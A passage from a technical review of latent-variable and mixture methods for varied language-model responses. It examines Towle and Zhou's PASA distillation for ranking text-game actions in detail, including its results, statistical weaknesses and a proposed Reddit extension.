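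Wen and colleagues keep the hard assignments but require that every decoder get the same number of examples. Suppose decoder A starts slightly ahead of decoder B, and its Q is 0.90 for "west", 0.80 for "examine furnace", 0.60 for "eat coal" and 0.55 for "put coal in furnace". Hard EM gives A all four. With equal shares, the assignment with the highest total Q gives A the first two and B the two coal actions, where A's Q exceeds B's by the least. Wen and colleagues did this for 640 examples at a time, 64 per decoder, and finding the best assignment took less than 1% of the training time.

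The table shows their results on Weibo for ten replies to each post. Precision and recall use BLEU-2, and the combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. Similarity measures how much the ten replies overlap, so a lower score means the replies are more varied.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Combined | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decoder, beam search | 17.57 | 5.62 | 8.51 | 65.46 |
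| One decoder, top-p sampling | 17.44 | 7.04 | 10.03 | 44.55 |
| Ten, soft EM | 16.03 | 3.89 | 6.27 | 86.25 |
| Ten, hard EM | 1.61 | 3.22 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| Ten, fixed random shares | 14.41 | 5.65 | 8.12 | 46.60 |
| Ten, equal-size hard EM | 14.55 | 7.77 | 10.13 | 22.32 |

Hard EM's similarity of 0.00 comes from untrained decoders repeating random words, so it is not evidence of useful diversity. Equal-size hard EM had the best recall. It also clearly beat random shares, so part of its advantage comes from matching replies to decoders.

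The comparison with top-p sampling is less favorable, since one ordinary model sampled this way came within 0.1 of the combined score of ten decoders. On film subtitles, the latent variable had a bigger advantage over top-p sampling, 3.76 to 2.51, but even beam search scored 3.46 there. Wen and colleagues point out that sampling is sensitive to its settings, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

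The decoders specialised, though their differences did not obviously correspond to different intents. One tended to write short questions, and two others often used the word for "like" or "love".

The number of decoders also determines which responses the model can produce. With two decoders, each has to cover half the players at the furnace, and "put coal in furnace" is not the most common action in either half, however the players are split. One decoder could be devoted to that action if there were ten.

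### Competing adapters in larger models

Letzelter, Malard and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Learning of Low-Rank Adapters for Language Modeling*, applied the same idea to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each training example, the set of adapters with the lowest loss gets most of the update. To make sure the other sets are also trained, they either give them a small share of the update, such as 5% between them, or spread the training evenly at first and concentrate it gradually. *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration* (2026) describes a similar rule, meant to stop its adapters from all converging on the same "averaged optimum".

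In their most direct test, Letzelter and colleagues translated half the captions in an image dataset into French and trained two sets of adapters without labelling the captions by language. One set specialised in French and was the better fit for about 89% of the French captions, while the other specialised in English and was the better fit for about 97% of the English ones. An ordinary model with the same number of trainable parameters sometimes gave two English captions and no French one. Caption quality rose from 0.411 to 0.464 in French and fell from 0.756 to 0.722 in English.

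The ordinary model used a form of beam search that penalises repetition. Half its training captions were French, so a well-calibrated model that instead sampled two captions would produce at least one in French about three times in four. The test shows that competing adapters can separate two modes cleanly, but it doesn't show that ordinary training had lost one of them.

In a second experiment, Letzelter and colleagues generated sequences of 1s and 2s from two random processes, and found that the ordinary model's transition probabilities were close to the average of the two. Even a perfect model would give this result, because they define a transition probability as the probability of the next symbol given only the current one. The result is therefore not evidence that ordinary training averages the two modes. The whole sequence can be used to infer which process generated it. Suppose one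 process repeats the last symbol 90% of the time and the other switches 90% of the time. After a single symbol, the correct chance of a repeat is 50%. After four identical symbols in a row, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of the repeating process, and the correct chance of a repeat is about 90%.

Competing adapters also don't necessarily discover intents. The winner-takes-all loss counts only the set of adapters that best fits each example. In the furnace example with three sets, splitting by intent reduces the loss to at most 0.69. But assigning one set to "west", one to "examine furnace" and one to both coal actions reduces it to 0.17, the lowest possible. Greedy decoding from the third set then gives "eat coal".

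### Whether a large model needs a latent variable

Fleuret (2025), in *The Free Transformer*, accepts that a large enough model with enough data can represent the full range of responses without z. His example is a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. Without z, the model would never select which kind to write. It would keep inferring the kind from the words it had already produced.

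Fleuret argues that this is needlessly hard. For example, suppose Z is a coin flip, and each bit in a sequence copies Z with a 10% chance of error. A model given Z only needs to learn that each bit matches it 90% of the time. Without Z, the model has to recalculate the chance that the next bit is 1 at every step. That chance starts at 50%, then rises to 82% after one 1 and to 89% after two. A few wrong tokens can also make the whole output go wrong.

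The Free Transformer is a language model that receives a random latent variable z for each token, halfway through its layers. During training, a recognition network made of the lower half of the model and one extra layer infers z from the whole text. To prevent collapse, the loss includes the KL penalty only above a threshold, a technique called free bits, so z can carry a little information without penalty.

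A small experiment compared thresholds using training sequences of underscores, each with a run of eight identical letters somewhere in it and scattered exclamation marks as noise. With 1/64 of a bit per token, the model ignored z. With 1/8, z encoded where the letters went, and with 1 bit it encoded the noise as well. With 8 bits, z encoded the entire sequence and the output was garbled, because z is random during generation and the decoder had learned only to copy from it. Models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters failed in the same way at 4 bits per token. The threshold therefore has to be high enough to prevent posterior collapse but low enough that z doesn't encode the whole sequence.

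Fleuret then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with a limit of half a bit. It scored 29.9% on a set of programming problems, compared with 26.8% for an ordinary model, and 62.3% compared with 59.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It did slightly worse on several other tests, and it used about 3% more computation. These benchmarks are scored on a single correct answer, so they don't measure whether the model's responses cover a wider range.

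Other recent designs put a plan or a compressed draft before the text. *Latent Thought Models with Variational Bayes Inference-Time Computation* (Kong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) guides a decoder with latent "thought vectors". *iCLP* (2025) learns a fixed set of codes and builds reasoning plans from them. *Cola2* (2026) generates a sequence of continuous latents that a second network expands into tokens.

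### Random prefixes

A simpler way to supply randomness before the first token is to add it to the input. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) put a meaningless random string, or seed, in front of every training example, then gave the trained model new seeds. Different seeds led to different outputs, even with greedy decoding.

They tested this on small artificial tasks that require planning ahead. In one, the model has learned a set of parents and their children, and must output two siblings followed by their shared parent. The natural method is to pick the parent first. A model that learns to predict the next token doesn't need to do this, because by the time it reaches the parent it has already seen both children and can look up what they have in common. But without picking the parent first, it has to learn directly which children are siblings.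 With 10 parents and 20 children each, that means learning roughly 4,000 pairs rather than 200 parent-child links.

The score was the share of outputs that were valid, new and different from one another. Without seeds, a 2-billion-parameter model scored close to zero on these tasks, even when sampling with a temperature, because it kept producing the same few outputs. It did much better with seeds. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that a seed lets the model settle on one plan and carry it out, instead of weighing all the possible plans at every token, but they say they don't understand why arbitrary strings work. For a smaller model, the advantage on two of the four tasks depended on a common setting that restricts sampling to the 50 most probable tokens. It isn't known whether the method works on realistic text.

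A seed acts like a latent variable without a recognition network. Training doesn't link similar responses to similar seeds, so a seed that produces "put coal in furnace" in one room may produce any kind of action in the next. A developer can therefore use seeds to get varied responses, but not to request a particular kind.

### Dividing up what a model already knows

A developer in 2026 would normally start from a pre-trained model, which makes posterior collapse harder to avoid. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) point out in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* that such a model already fits the response distribution without z, so a solution that ignores z is available from the first step of training. That solution is also an optimum of the standard objective. When they trained with this objective, the model kept its response distribution and did not use z.

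The tasks, such as sorting a list or finding a path through a grid, can each be solved by several known strategies, and the original model's internal states did reveal which one it was using. In this setting, a latent variable makes the existing kinds of response separately available but does not widen their range. This claim is more modest than the third premise, but the evidence supports it better.

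Their remedy changes which tokens count. They weight each token's loss by roughly

α/T + (1 − α) bₜ^γ / Σ bₛ^γ,

where T is the length of the response, bₜ is the original model's loss on token t, and α and γ are settings. In "put coal in furnace", nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word. Once a player has typed "put", the rest follows. Uniform weights would give "put" a quarter of the total, but with a low α it gets almost all of it, and that is where knowing the intent helps. They also divide the loss by the original model's average loss, so that the KL penalty competes with the fraction of the uncertainty that z removes. Otherwise the penalty could swamp the small absolute gains available in a model that already predicts well.

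Altabaa and Lafferty distinguish two requirements for a useful z. Different values should produce different strategies on the same problem, and each value should keep its meaning from one problem to the next. A developer who selects responses by fixing z depends on the second requirement. If a value means "solve the puzzle" at the furnace and "mess about" at a locked door, someone would have to work out its meaning again in every room. With the new objective, a value of z produced the same strategy across problems, and the model's overall response distribution stayed close to the original. But these were algorithmic tasks with a handful of clearly distinct strategies, and the intents behind a conversation are much harder to tell apart.

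## The PASA method: a teacher that models every action and a student that learns the best one

Towle and Zhou's PASA (Posterior Action Selection from Discrete Latent Variables) uses its latent variable, z, only during training, unlike most of the models in the previous section, which use theirs when they respond. The teacher infers a value of z from the action a player took. The student has no latent variable, and it plays without the teacher once training ends.

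### Two records of people playing games

The method needs a list of the possible actions at each point in a game. In *Interactive Fiction Games*, Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2019) introduced Jericho, software that lets a program play text games and can produce such a list. They estimate that 700 words can form 240 billion four-word commands. A game might recognize 100 million of these, and perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation.

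To find these *valid actions*, Jericho saves the game, fills templates such as "put _ in _" with the objects at hand, and tries each command, restoring the saved game after each one. It counts a command as valid if the command changes the game's internal record of objects and places. "Examine furnace" would usually not be valid, because looking at a furnace changes nothing in that record.

The larger of the two datasets, ClubFloyd, comes from an online archive of people playing text games together. Yao, Rao and colleagues collected it to train CALM in *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020). The dataset has 426 transcripts covering 590 games. Towle and Zhou could extract a final score from 83 of them, and the scores varied widely. Even the best players had explored a great deal, and some had reloaded saved games.

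The smaller dataset, the Jericho Walkthroughs, consists of the 28 winning walkthroughs mentioned earlier.

| | ClubFloyd | Jericho Walkthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 590 | 28 |
| Pairs of context and action | 210,626 | 6,149 |
| Average moves per score increase | 18.2 | 9.7 |
| Quality of the actions | mixed | best only |
| Role in PASA | what is possible | what is best |

The 18.2 figure excludes transcripts that never report a score increase, so the real gap is probably larger. Towle and Zhou trained on 4,523 of the walkthrough pairs and tested on the other 1,626, which come from different games. They also removed transcripts of Jericho's games from ClubFloyd, so the test games are new to the model.

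### The student

The student doesn't write commands. It picks one from a list. It uses DistilBERT, a small transformer with 66 million parameters that turns a piece of text into a vector (a list of numbers). The context consists of the game's previous message, the player's last command and the game's latest message. DistilBERT turns the context into a vector h_c and each candidate action into a vector h_x. The action's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

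p(x|c) = exp(h_c · h_x) / Σ exp(h_c · h_x′),

where the sum is over all the candidates x′. The game engine supplies the candidates, about 18 per situation in the test games. So coverage, in the sense of being able to produce each valid action, comes from the engine, and the model only has to rank.

Training uses cross-entropy on the recorded action, but the wrong candidates differ between the datasets. For the walkthroughs, they are the other valid actions. Towle and Zhou had no list of valid actions for ClubFloyd, so they used the actions from the other examples in the same batch of eight, which players had typed in other situations.

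This changes what the model learns. Suppose one candidate comes from p(x|c) and the others from p(x), the distribution of actions over all situations. The chance that a given candidate is the recorded one is then proportional to

p(x|c) / p(x),

so the best possible score is log p(x|c) − log p(x), plus a constant. That is the mutual-information formula that Li and colleagues used to avoid dull replies, with λ = 1. In the furnace example it ranked "west" last, so a student that learned this ratio would do the same, with no latent variable and no teacher. CALM learns p(x|c) in the ordinary way, so part of the contrast between CALM's "west" and PASA's "put coal in furnace" may come from the choice of wrong candidates.

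### The teacher

The teacher has the same design as the student, with two small networks added. For each training example:

1. The *recognition network* takes the vectors for the context and the recorded action, and gives a probability to each of the K possible values of z.
2. The program draws one value from those probabilities.
3. The *prediction network* combines the context vector with this value into a new vector, h_c,z, which replaces h_c in the score.

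The recognition network couldn't learn through an ordinary random draw, because a tiny change in the probabilities usually leaves the drawn value the same. Towle and Zhou therefore use the Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to each value's score and then applies a sharp softmax instead of taking the highest score. The result is close to a single choice but still shifts slightly when the scores do.

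The prediction network is a single layer, h_c,z = W[h_c; z], where z is a list with a 1 in one place and 0 in the others. Multiplying W by this list picks out one column, b_z, so the score of an action becomes

(A h_c) · h_x + b_z · h_x,

where A is the rest of W. The second term doesn't contain the context. If the layer has no further nonlinear step, and Towle and Zhou's formula shows none, each value of z gives every action a fixed bonus or penalty that is the same in every room. This gives z the consistency that Altabaa and Lafferty looked for. But z can't favour "put coal in furnace" only when the furnace is open. The first term has to do that.

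### Three ways to give z a meaning

Towle and Zhou tried three versions of z. In the "latent" version, z has eight values and the model decides what they mean. To make it use all eight, they add a penalty from Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi (2018), in *Unsupervised Discrete Sentence Representation Learning for Interpretable Neural Dialog Generation*. It averages the recognition network's output over a batch and measures the KL divergence of that average, q′(z), from equal use:

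Σ q′(z) log [q′(z) / (1/8)].

The penalty is zero if the recognition network confidently assigns one-eighth of the actions to each value of z. It is also zero if the network gives every value a probability of one-eighth for every action, which would be posterior collapse. So the penalty allows z to be informative but doesn't require it. The main loss encourages an informative z, because knowing z makes the action easier to predict.

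A batch of eight also gives only a rough estimate of the average. Even if all eight values were equally common overall and the recognition network were always certain, a random batch would incur an average penalty of 0.52 nats, because some values would repeat and others would be missing.

In the "persona" version, z identifies the speaker. Towle and Zhou count each of the 375 transcripts in the training data as one speaker and train the recognition network to predict which speaker an action came from. Since ClubFloyd players play together, each "speaker" is a group playing a particular game or games. They drop this part of the loss on the walkthroughs because no labels link the walkthrough writers to ClubFloyd speakers.

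In the "intent" version, simple rules sort actions into five kinds, and the recognition network learns to predict the kind. Four of the kinds come from NAIL, an earlier rule-based program for playing text games.

| Intent | Rule | Share of training actions |
|---|---|---|
| navigate | "north", "east" and so on | 29% |
| examine | "examine", "look" | 21% |
| hoard | "take", "get", "inventory" and so on | 10% |
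| interact | any other verb with a noun | 14% |
| other | everything else | 26% |

More values don't necessarily make z more informative. On held-out ClubFloyd moves, the student picked the recorded action from ten candidates 53.3% of the time. The teacher, which infers z from the recorded action, picked it 57.8% of the time with eight free values and 65.0% with five intents, but only 59.4% with 375 speakers, because knowing which group is playing gives little information about its next move.

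However, the intents don't separate good actions from bad ones. "Put coal in furnace" and "eat coal" both combine a verb with a noun, so both count as "interact". If a developer fixed z at "interact", a teacher that had matched the players' frequencies would give a higher probability to eating the coal than to putting it in the furnace, because 15% of players did the first and 10% did the second.

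### Four stages of training

The stages run in this order:

1. Pre-train the student on ClubFloyd.
2. Pre-train the teacher on ClubFloyd.
3. Fine-tune the teacher on the walkthroughs.
4. Train the student on the walkthroughs, using both the recorded moves and the teacher's probabilities.

According to the paper, each model trains for one pass through ClubFloyd and three through the walkthroughs. The commands on Towle and Zhou's code page instead specify three passes through ClubFloyd and one through the walkthroughs. No model took more than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

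The teacher learns "what is possible" only in stage 2. In stage 3, before the student learns from it, the teacher also trains on thousands of winning moves, which shift its probabilities towards the best action. The student therefore learns what ordinary players do only to the extent that the teacher retains it after stage 3.

### Why PASA has no prior network

PASA leaves out the prior network, which the conditional variational autoencoder trains with the penalty KL(q(z|x,c)‖p(z|c)). One reason Towle and Zhou give is that this penalty, a reverse KL, makes the prior network cover only a few modes, which keeps the teacher from learning the full set of actions. Another is that it is hard to make z both predictable from the context and informative about the action.

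The claim about modes is mistaken because the prior network is the *second* argument of the divergence, and fitting the second argument has the opposite effect. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) describes the same term as forcing the prior to cover the posterior. The penalty averages over the values of z that the recognition network produces, and it becomes very large if the prior gives one of them almost no probability.

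The best prior also has an exact form. As shown earlier, the average penalty for a context is the mutual information between z and the response, plus the mismatch KL(q(z|c)‖p(z|c)). Only the mismatch depends on the prior, and it is zero when

p(z|c) = q(z|c) = Σ p(x|c) q(z|x,c).

So the best prior is the average of the posteriors. Tomczak and Welling derived this in *VAE with a VampPrior* (2017) for models without a context, and *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) gives the conditional form. For the three invented intents at the furnace, the best prior gives "explore" 60% and the other two 20% each. A prior that gave "explore" 98% and the others 1% each would add 0.90 nats to the average penalty.

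The direction would hardly matter in PASA, because a prior over five or eight discrete values can take any set of probabilities and could therefore match the average posterior exactly either way. With a continuous z, a single bell curve could only approximate the average posterior, and would spread out to do so.

The term "reverse KL" does fit the recognition network, which is the first argument of the KL divergence. The penalty pulls that network towards values the prior already favours. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi showed that because the penalty contains the mutual information, reducing the penalty removes information from z. In the extreme case, if the context fully determined z, then z couldn't add any information about the action.

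This objection applies only if training the prior network also changes the recognition network. Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi avoided the conflict by training the recognition network separately, then training another network to predict its output from the context. That second network learns the average of the posteriors without changing them. Towle and Zhou could have done the same, and the conflict is even weaker in their intent version, where rules fix the meaning of z.

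Because the teacher has no prior, it needs the correct action to set z, so it can't play a game by itself. Towle and Zhou use distillation to train a model that can.

### Soft targets at a temperature of 20

Distillation began as a way to make models smaller. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. They argued that the probabilities a large model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, an image classifier shown a BMW gives "garbage truck" a low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. A hard target, which marks only the correct answer, leaves out this difference.

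In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student answered "3" too rarely at first, but after they corrected this bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had never trained on one. Soft targets can therefore teach a student about answers that are never correct in its own training data.

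A well-trained teacher is often so confident that its soft targets are almost the same as hard ones. Hinton and colleagues' solution was to divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax, in both models:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the logit of option i. This is the same temperature that developers use in sampling, but here it applies during training, and the finished student goes back to a temperature of 1.

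Towle and Zhou use a temperature of T = 20. They explain that the teacher has already seen the training data by stage 4, so its probabilities are very sharp at T = 1. Suppose its logits for three actions at the furnace are 40, 20 and 0.

| Action | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| put coal in furnace | 40 | almost exactly 1 | 0.67 |
| west | 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.24 |
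| eat coal | 0 | smaller still | 0.09 |

The student matches these figures at the same temperature of 20, so a perfect match would give it the same gaps between logits as the teacher. At a temperature of 1, it would then choose "put coal in furnace" almost every time, rather than "eat coal" 9% of the time. It would also have learned that "west" is a better choice than "eat coal".

The full loss adds the soft targets to the hard ones:

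L = −Σ p_teacher(x) log p_student(x) − β Σ p_data(x) log p_student(x),

where p_data is the hard target from the walkthrough. The temperature of 20 applies only to the first sum, and β is 1.

The hard targets influence the student more than the soft targets do, even though the two sums have equal weights. Hinton and colleagues note that the updates from soft targets shrink roughly as 1/T², and advise multiplying them by T², which would be 400 here. Towle and Zhou's loss, as written, has no such factor. If a student starts by giving the three actions equal probability, the hard target pushes up the logit of "put coal in furnace" with a strength of 1 − 0.33 = 0.67, while the soft targets push it up by (0.67 − 0.33)/20, or about 0.017. The hard target's effect is 40 times as strong, and the two become equal only once the student gives the winning move a probability of about 99%. If the code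 follows the written formula, the student learns directly from the walkthroughs, and the teacher mostly makes small adjustments.

### The teacher sees the answer

The loss treats the teacher's probabilities as depending only on the context, but they also depend on z, which the recognition network infers from the correct action. At the furnace, the teacher in the intent version has in effect received the hint "interact" before it scores any action. It ranks "west" lower partly because of that hint, which the student never gets.

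Researchers call such a hint privileged information, meaning that a model has it during training but not in use. Vapnik and Vashist introduced the idea in 2009. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues give the example of a program that learns to recognise cancer in biopsy images. During training, it can also use an oncologist's written report on each image, but a new patient's image comes without one. They propose training a teacher on the reports alone, then training a student on the images with the teacher's softened probabilities as extra targets.

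PASA's teacher sees both the ordinary input and the hint. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, studied this arrangement for ranking search results. Under the definition they adopt, a feature is privileged only if it has mutual information with the answer beyond what the ordinary input provides. The usual penalty on z would reduce this extra mutual information.

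A hint that makes the teacher much better doesn't necessarily help the student more. Yang and colleagues used Amazon's search logs to train models to predict purchases, and varied the teacher's privileged features. The scores are relative to a model trained without a teacher.

| What the teacher also sees | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| The product's position on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
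| Whether the user clicked on it | 2.121 | 1.082 |
| Whether the user added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The best teacher produced the worst of these students, though the differences between students are small. Yang and colleagues explain that a very predictive hint lets the teacher account for the noise in individual answers, and the student then tries to learn that noise. Walkthroughs contain similar noise. If a player needs both a lamp and a rope, it may not matter which they pick up first, but the walkthrough records only one order as correct.

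Their mathematical analysis of linear models raises a further doubt about PASA. In these models, a hint helps because the teacher can use it to explain some of the variation that a student would otherwise treat as noise. With n examples that have recorded answers and m that have only the hint, the error from this variation falls roughly as 1/(n + m) instead of 1/n. But PASA distils on the same 4,523 pairs that it used to fine-tune the teacher, so m is zero. It also couldn't add examples without answers, because it needs the answer to work out the hint. When m = 0 and the teacher's predictions are the only targets, a linear student is identical to one trained without a teacher. PASA's networks aren't linear, so its teacher may still help, but this theory doesn't explain why.

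The same arrangement is now common in training language models to reason. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026) review methods in which the teacher is a copy of the student that also sees privileged information, such as a worked solution. The student attempts the problem, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each token of the attempt. Based partly on work in robotics, they suggest that privileged information is safe if the student could reconstruct it from what it sees in use, and harmful if the student would have to memorise it.

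*DOPD* (2026) compares several kinds of hint given to the teacher. Robert and Qader report that students scored 63.0 on a set of exam questions when the teacher had no hint, 59.5 when it had the final answer, and 71.3 when it had an outline of the steps without the working. PASA's intent is closer to an outline than to an answer because it narrows the choice to one kind of action, and a student that sees coal and an open furnace has some chance of guessing the intent.

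Only the walkthroughs determine which actions are desirable. The teacher trains on them in stage 3, and they serve as the hard targets in stage 4. The hint and the distillation don't supply this information, because none of the three versions of z has a value for "good move" and the loss contains no game score. If a developer replaced the walkthroughs with 28 lists of the quickest ways to lose, the same four stages would train a student to lose.

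## What the text-game experiments with PASA show

Towle and Zhou tested PASA on the 1,626 held-out walkthrough moves from nine games. For each move, a model ranked the valid actions, which numbered 17.8 on average. The score, recall@1, is the percentage of moves for which the model ranked the walkthrough's action first. Random guessing would score at least 6%.

### A baseline built for a different job

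The baseline was CALM, a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters that Yao and colleagues fine-tuned on ClubFloyd. CALM generates commands instead of choosing from a list, so Towle and Zhou ranked the valid actions by the total log-probability CALM gave to their tokens. This orders the actions by how likely a ClubFloyd player would be to type them.

Yao and colleagues designed CALM to propose candidate actions, not to pick the best one. It generated 30 commands at each point in a game, and they trained a separate agent by reinforcement learning to choose among them based on the game's score. Across 28 games, that agent averaged 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 1.8% for an agent that chose among CALM's commands at random.

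Their results also suggest that CALM hadn't lost the rarer useful actions. Its ten most probable commands were usually simple and common, such as "east". The agent averaged 5.6% when it could choose only from those ten, and 9.6% when it could choose from the top twenty. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the more complex commands further down the list. In one room of Zork I, for example, CALM's suggestions included the best action, "move rug". CALM had trained on one response per context, so this is further evidence against the second premise in its literal form.

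### Where the 49% comes from

| Model | Training on the walkthroughs | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | none | 37.1 |
| CALM, fine-tuned | recorded moves | 41.6 |
| Student alone | recorded moves | 47.2 |
| PASA, persona version | recorded moves and teacher | 47.5 |
| PASA, latent version | recorded moves and teacher | 54.2 |
| PASA, intent version | recorded moves and teacher | 55.3 |

Towle and Zhou report an improvement of up to 49%, which is the intent version's gain over the CALM that never trained on a walkthrough. Its gain is 33% over the fine-tuned CALM and 17% over the student alone. The 49% gain equals 18.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning CALM accounts for 4.5 of these points, and switching from CALM to the student accounts for 5.6. The remaining 8.1 come from adding the teacher, and only they measure the effect of distillation.

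Fine-tuning helped CALM only a little, and Towle and Zhou infer that PASA's advantage comes mainly from separating the one-to-many task from the one-to-one task. But the student alone doesn't separate them, and it still beats the fine-tuned CALM. The student has about half as many parameters as CALM, but it is trained to tell the winning move from the other valid ones, which is what the test measures, while CALM is trained only to write the winning move.

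The experiments lack two useful comparisons. Testing the student without any training on the walkthroughs would show how much the walkthroughs helped this kind of model. It would also be useful to test CALM with its ranking corrected for how common each command is in general, as Li and colleagues did for chatbots. That correction needs no second training run and might rank "put coal in furnace" above "west".

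### Most of the teacher's benefit comes from two games

The table gives recall@1 for each game. The move counts aren't in the paper, but they follow from the percentages and add up to 1,626.

| Game | Moves | Valid actions | CALM, fine-tuned | Student alone | Persona | Latent | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zork1 | 396 | 16.9 | 33.1 | 51.5 | 53.0 | 48.2 | 52.8 |
| ludicorp | 364 | 15.5 | 54.1 | 66.2 | 70.6 | 69.2 | 70.6 |
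| deephome | 327 | 20.4 | 43.1 | 14.7 | 5.5 | 40.1 | 36.1 |
| temple | 181 | 16.1 | 49.2 | 70.7 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 79.6 |
| balances | 122 | 24.2 | 28.7 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 68.9 | 64.8 |
| ztuu | 84 | 34.8 | 33.3 | 27.4 | 21.4 | 29.8 | 26.2 |
| library | 52 | 8.6 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 34.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 |
| detective | 51 | 8.1 | 47.1 | 52.9 | 52.9 | 58.8 | 56.9 |
| pentari | 49 | 5.3 | 36.7 | 40.8 | 44.9 | 40.8 | 44.9 |

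The intent version beats both versions of CALM in six of the nine games. It loses in deephome and ztuu, and also in detective, where the original CALM scored 60.8.

The latent version got 113 more moves right than the student alone, with 83 of them in deephome, 24 in balances, and a net six in the other seven games. The intent version got 128 more right, including 70 in deephome and 19 in balances. In Zork I, which has the longest walkthrough, its teacher added five correct moves out of 396.

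The student alone fails badly in deephome, and the persona version does no better than guessing. Towle and Zhou found that the persona version kept choosing odd commands that rarely occur outside a particular game, such as "say manaz", which casts a spell, and "spells", which lists the spells the player knows. Each command is valid through most of its game, so a model that overrates it keeps making the same mistake.

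They suggest that the persona version overfitted because its latent variable has far more possible values than those of the other versions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the student alone has no latent variable and still scored only 14.7.

Part of the cause may be the student's training on ClubFloyd, which, as the previous section showed, favours actions that are rare in general. If players almost never type a command, the data contains little that would lower its score. Towle and Zhou attribute CALM's better result in deephome to the low probability it gives unusual commands. The same preference for common commands hurts CALM at the furnace.

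This pattern also affects how much to trust the results. The paper's text says that both the latent and intent versions beat the student alone at p < 0.01, but its table marks only the intent version as significant. The missing mark is probably an oversight, since a test that treats all 1,626 moves as independent would easily find both differences significant.

However, the moves aren't independent when a single bad habit can spoil most of a model's game. If each game counts as one observation, a paired t-test on the scores above gives p ≈ 0.04 for the intent version and p ≈ 0.12 for the latent version. Towle and Zhou also report only one score for each model, so we don't know how much the results would vary if they repeated the training.

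### What the experiment leaves open

The most important missing control is a teacher without a latent variable. Towle and Zhou compared students that had a latent-variable teacher with a student that had no teacher. Soft targets from an ordinary teacher might have produced the same gain.

The results outside deephome are at least consistent with this. On the other 1,299 moves, the student alone scored 55.4%, compared with 57.7% for the latent version, 58.0% for the persona version and 59.9% for the intent version. The three teachers' latent variables stand for very different things, yet the gains are of similar size. We'd expect this if the gains came from soft targets in general, but it could also mean that almost any latent variable helps.

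The experiment also assumes the third premise, that the teacher has the full range of responses, without testing it. The game engine supplies the valid actions, and Towle and Zhou measured how often the teacher picks the recorded action when it has a hint, but not how many of the valid actions it would choose under different values of z.

Ranking is also easier than playing. Each situation in the test comes from a winning game, so a model never has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that chooses correctly 55.3% of the time would make ten correct choices in a row about 0.3% of the time, if moves are independent. This estimate is somewhat unfair to PASA, because players can often recover from a wrong turn, and some of its "wrong" choices may be equally good moves that the walkthrough makes in a different order.

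Finally, recall@1 depends only on the student's top choice. A student that ranks "put coal in furnace" first gets a perfect score regardless of the probability it gives to "eat coal".

### The Reddit proposal

Towle and Zhou suggest extending PASA to Reddit. The comments on a post would be the possible actions, and the number of upvotes would be the reward. The test would be to pick the comment with the most upvotes.

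Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had already trained a model on a similar task, without a latent variable, in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. The model predicted which of two Reddit replies to the same context had the better score (upvotes minus downvotes), and it was right 68.3% of the time. Choosing the reply with the higher probability under an ordinary dialogue model was right only 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. On Reddit, as at the furnace, a response's probability is therefore almost useless for predicting whether people want it.

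However, upvotes are a noisy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that early replies attract more votes, and that a dull comment in a popular community can outscore a good one elsewhere, so they compared only replies to the same context that were posted within an hour of each other. The test that Towle and Zhou describe has no such time limit, so a model could do well partly by recognising the kind of comment people post early.

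There appears to be no published test of PASA on Reddit. The closest later work, *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), tested the reward but not the method. Scott and Roberts trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments to predict whether a comment will score at least 40% as high as the one it replies to. It was right 70.8% of the time. They then used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning for six language models, once with ordinary chat prompts and once with Reddit conversations.

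Scores on a humour-recognition test rose by 0.1 to 2.9 points. But scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell in nine of the 12 cases, including all six with ordinary chat prompts. Those six models never trained on Reddit text, so Scott and Roberts conclude that the reward itself conflicts with accuracy.

Predicting votes better can make the resulting model worse. When the reward model also received the name of the community and the time of posting, its accuracy rose by 3 to 4%. But one model trained with it, Falcon-1B, had a toxicity score of 0.100, compared with 0.041 for the version trained without that information. This is a problem for the Reddit proposal, because its test measures only how well a model picks the comment with the most votes.

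### What Towle and Zhou did next

Towle and Zhou's next papers did use Reddit, but for smart reply systems, which suggest a few short answers to a message so that the user can click one. The aim is for at least one suggestion to be right, so the developer wants to keep the range of responses instead of narrowing it to the best one.

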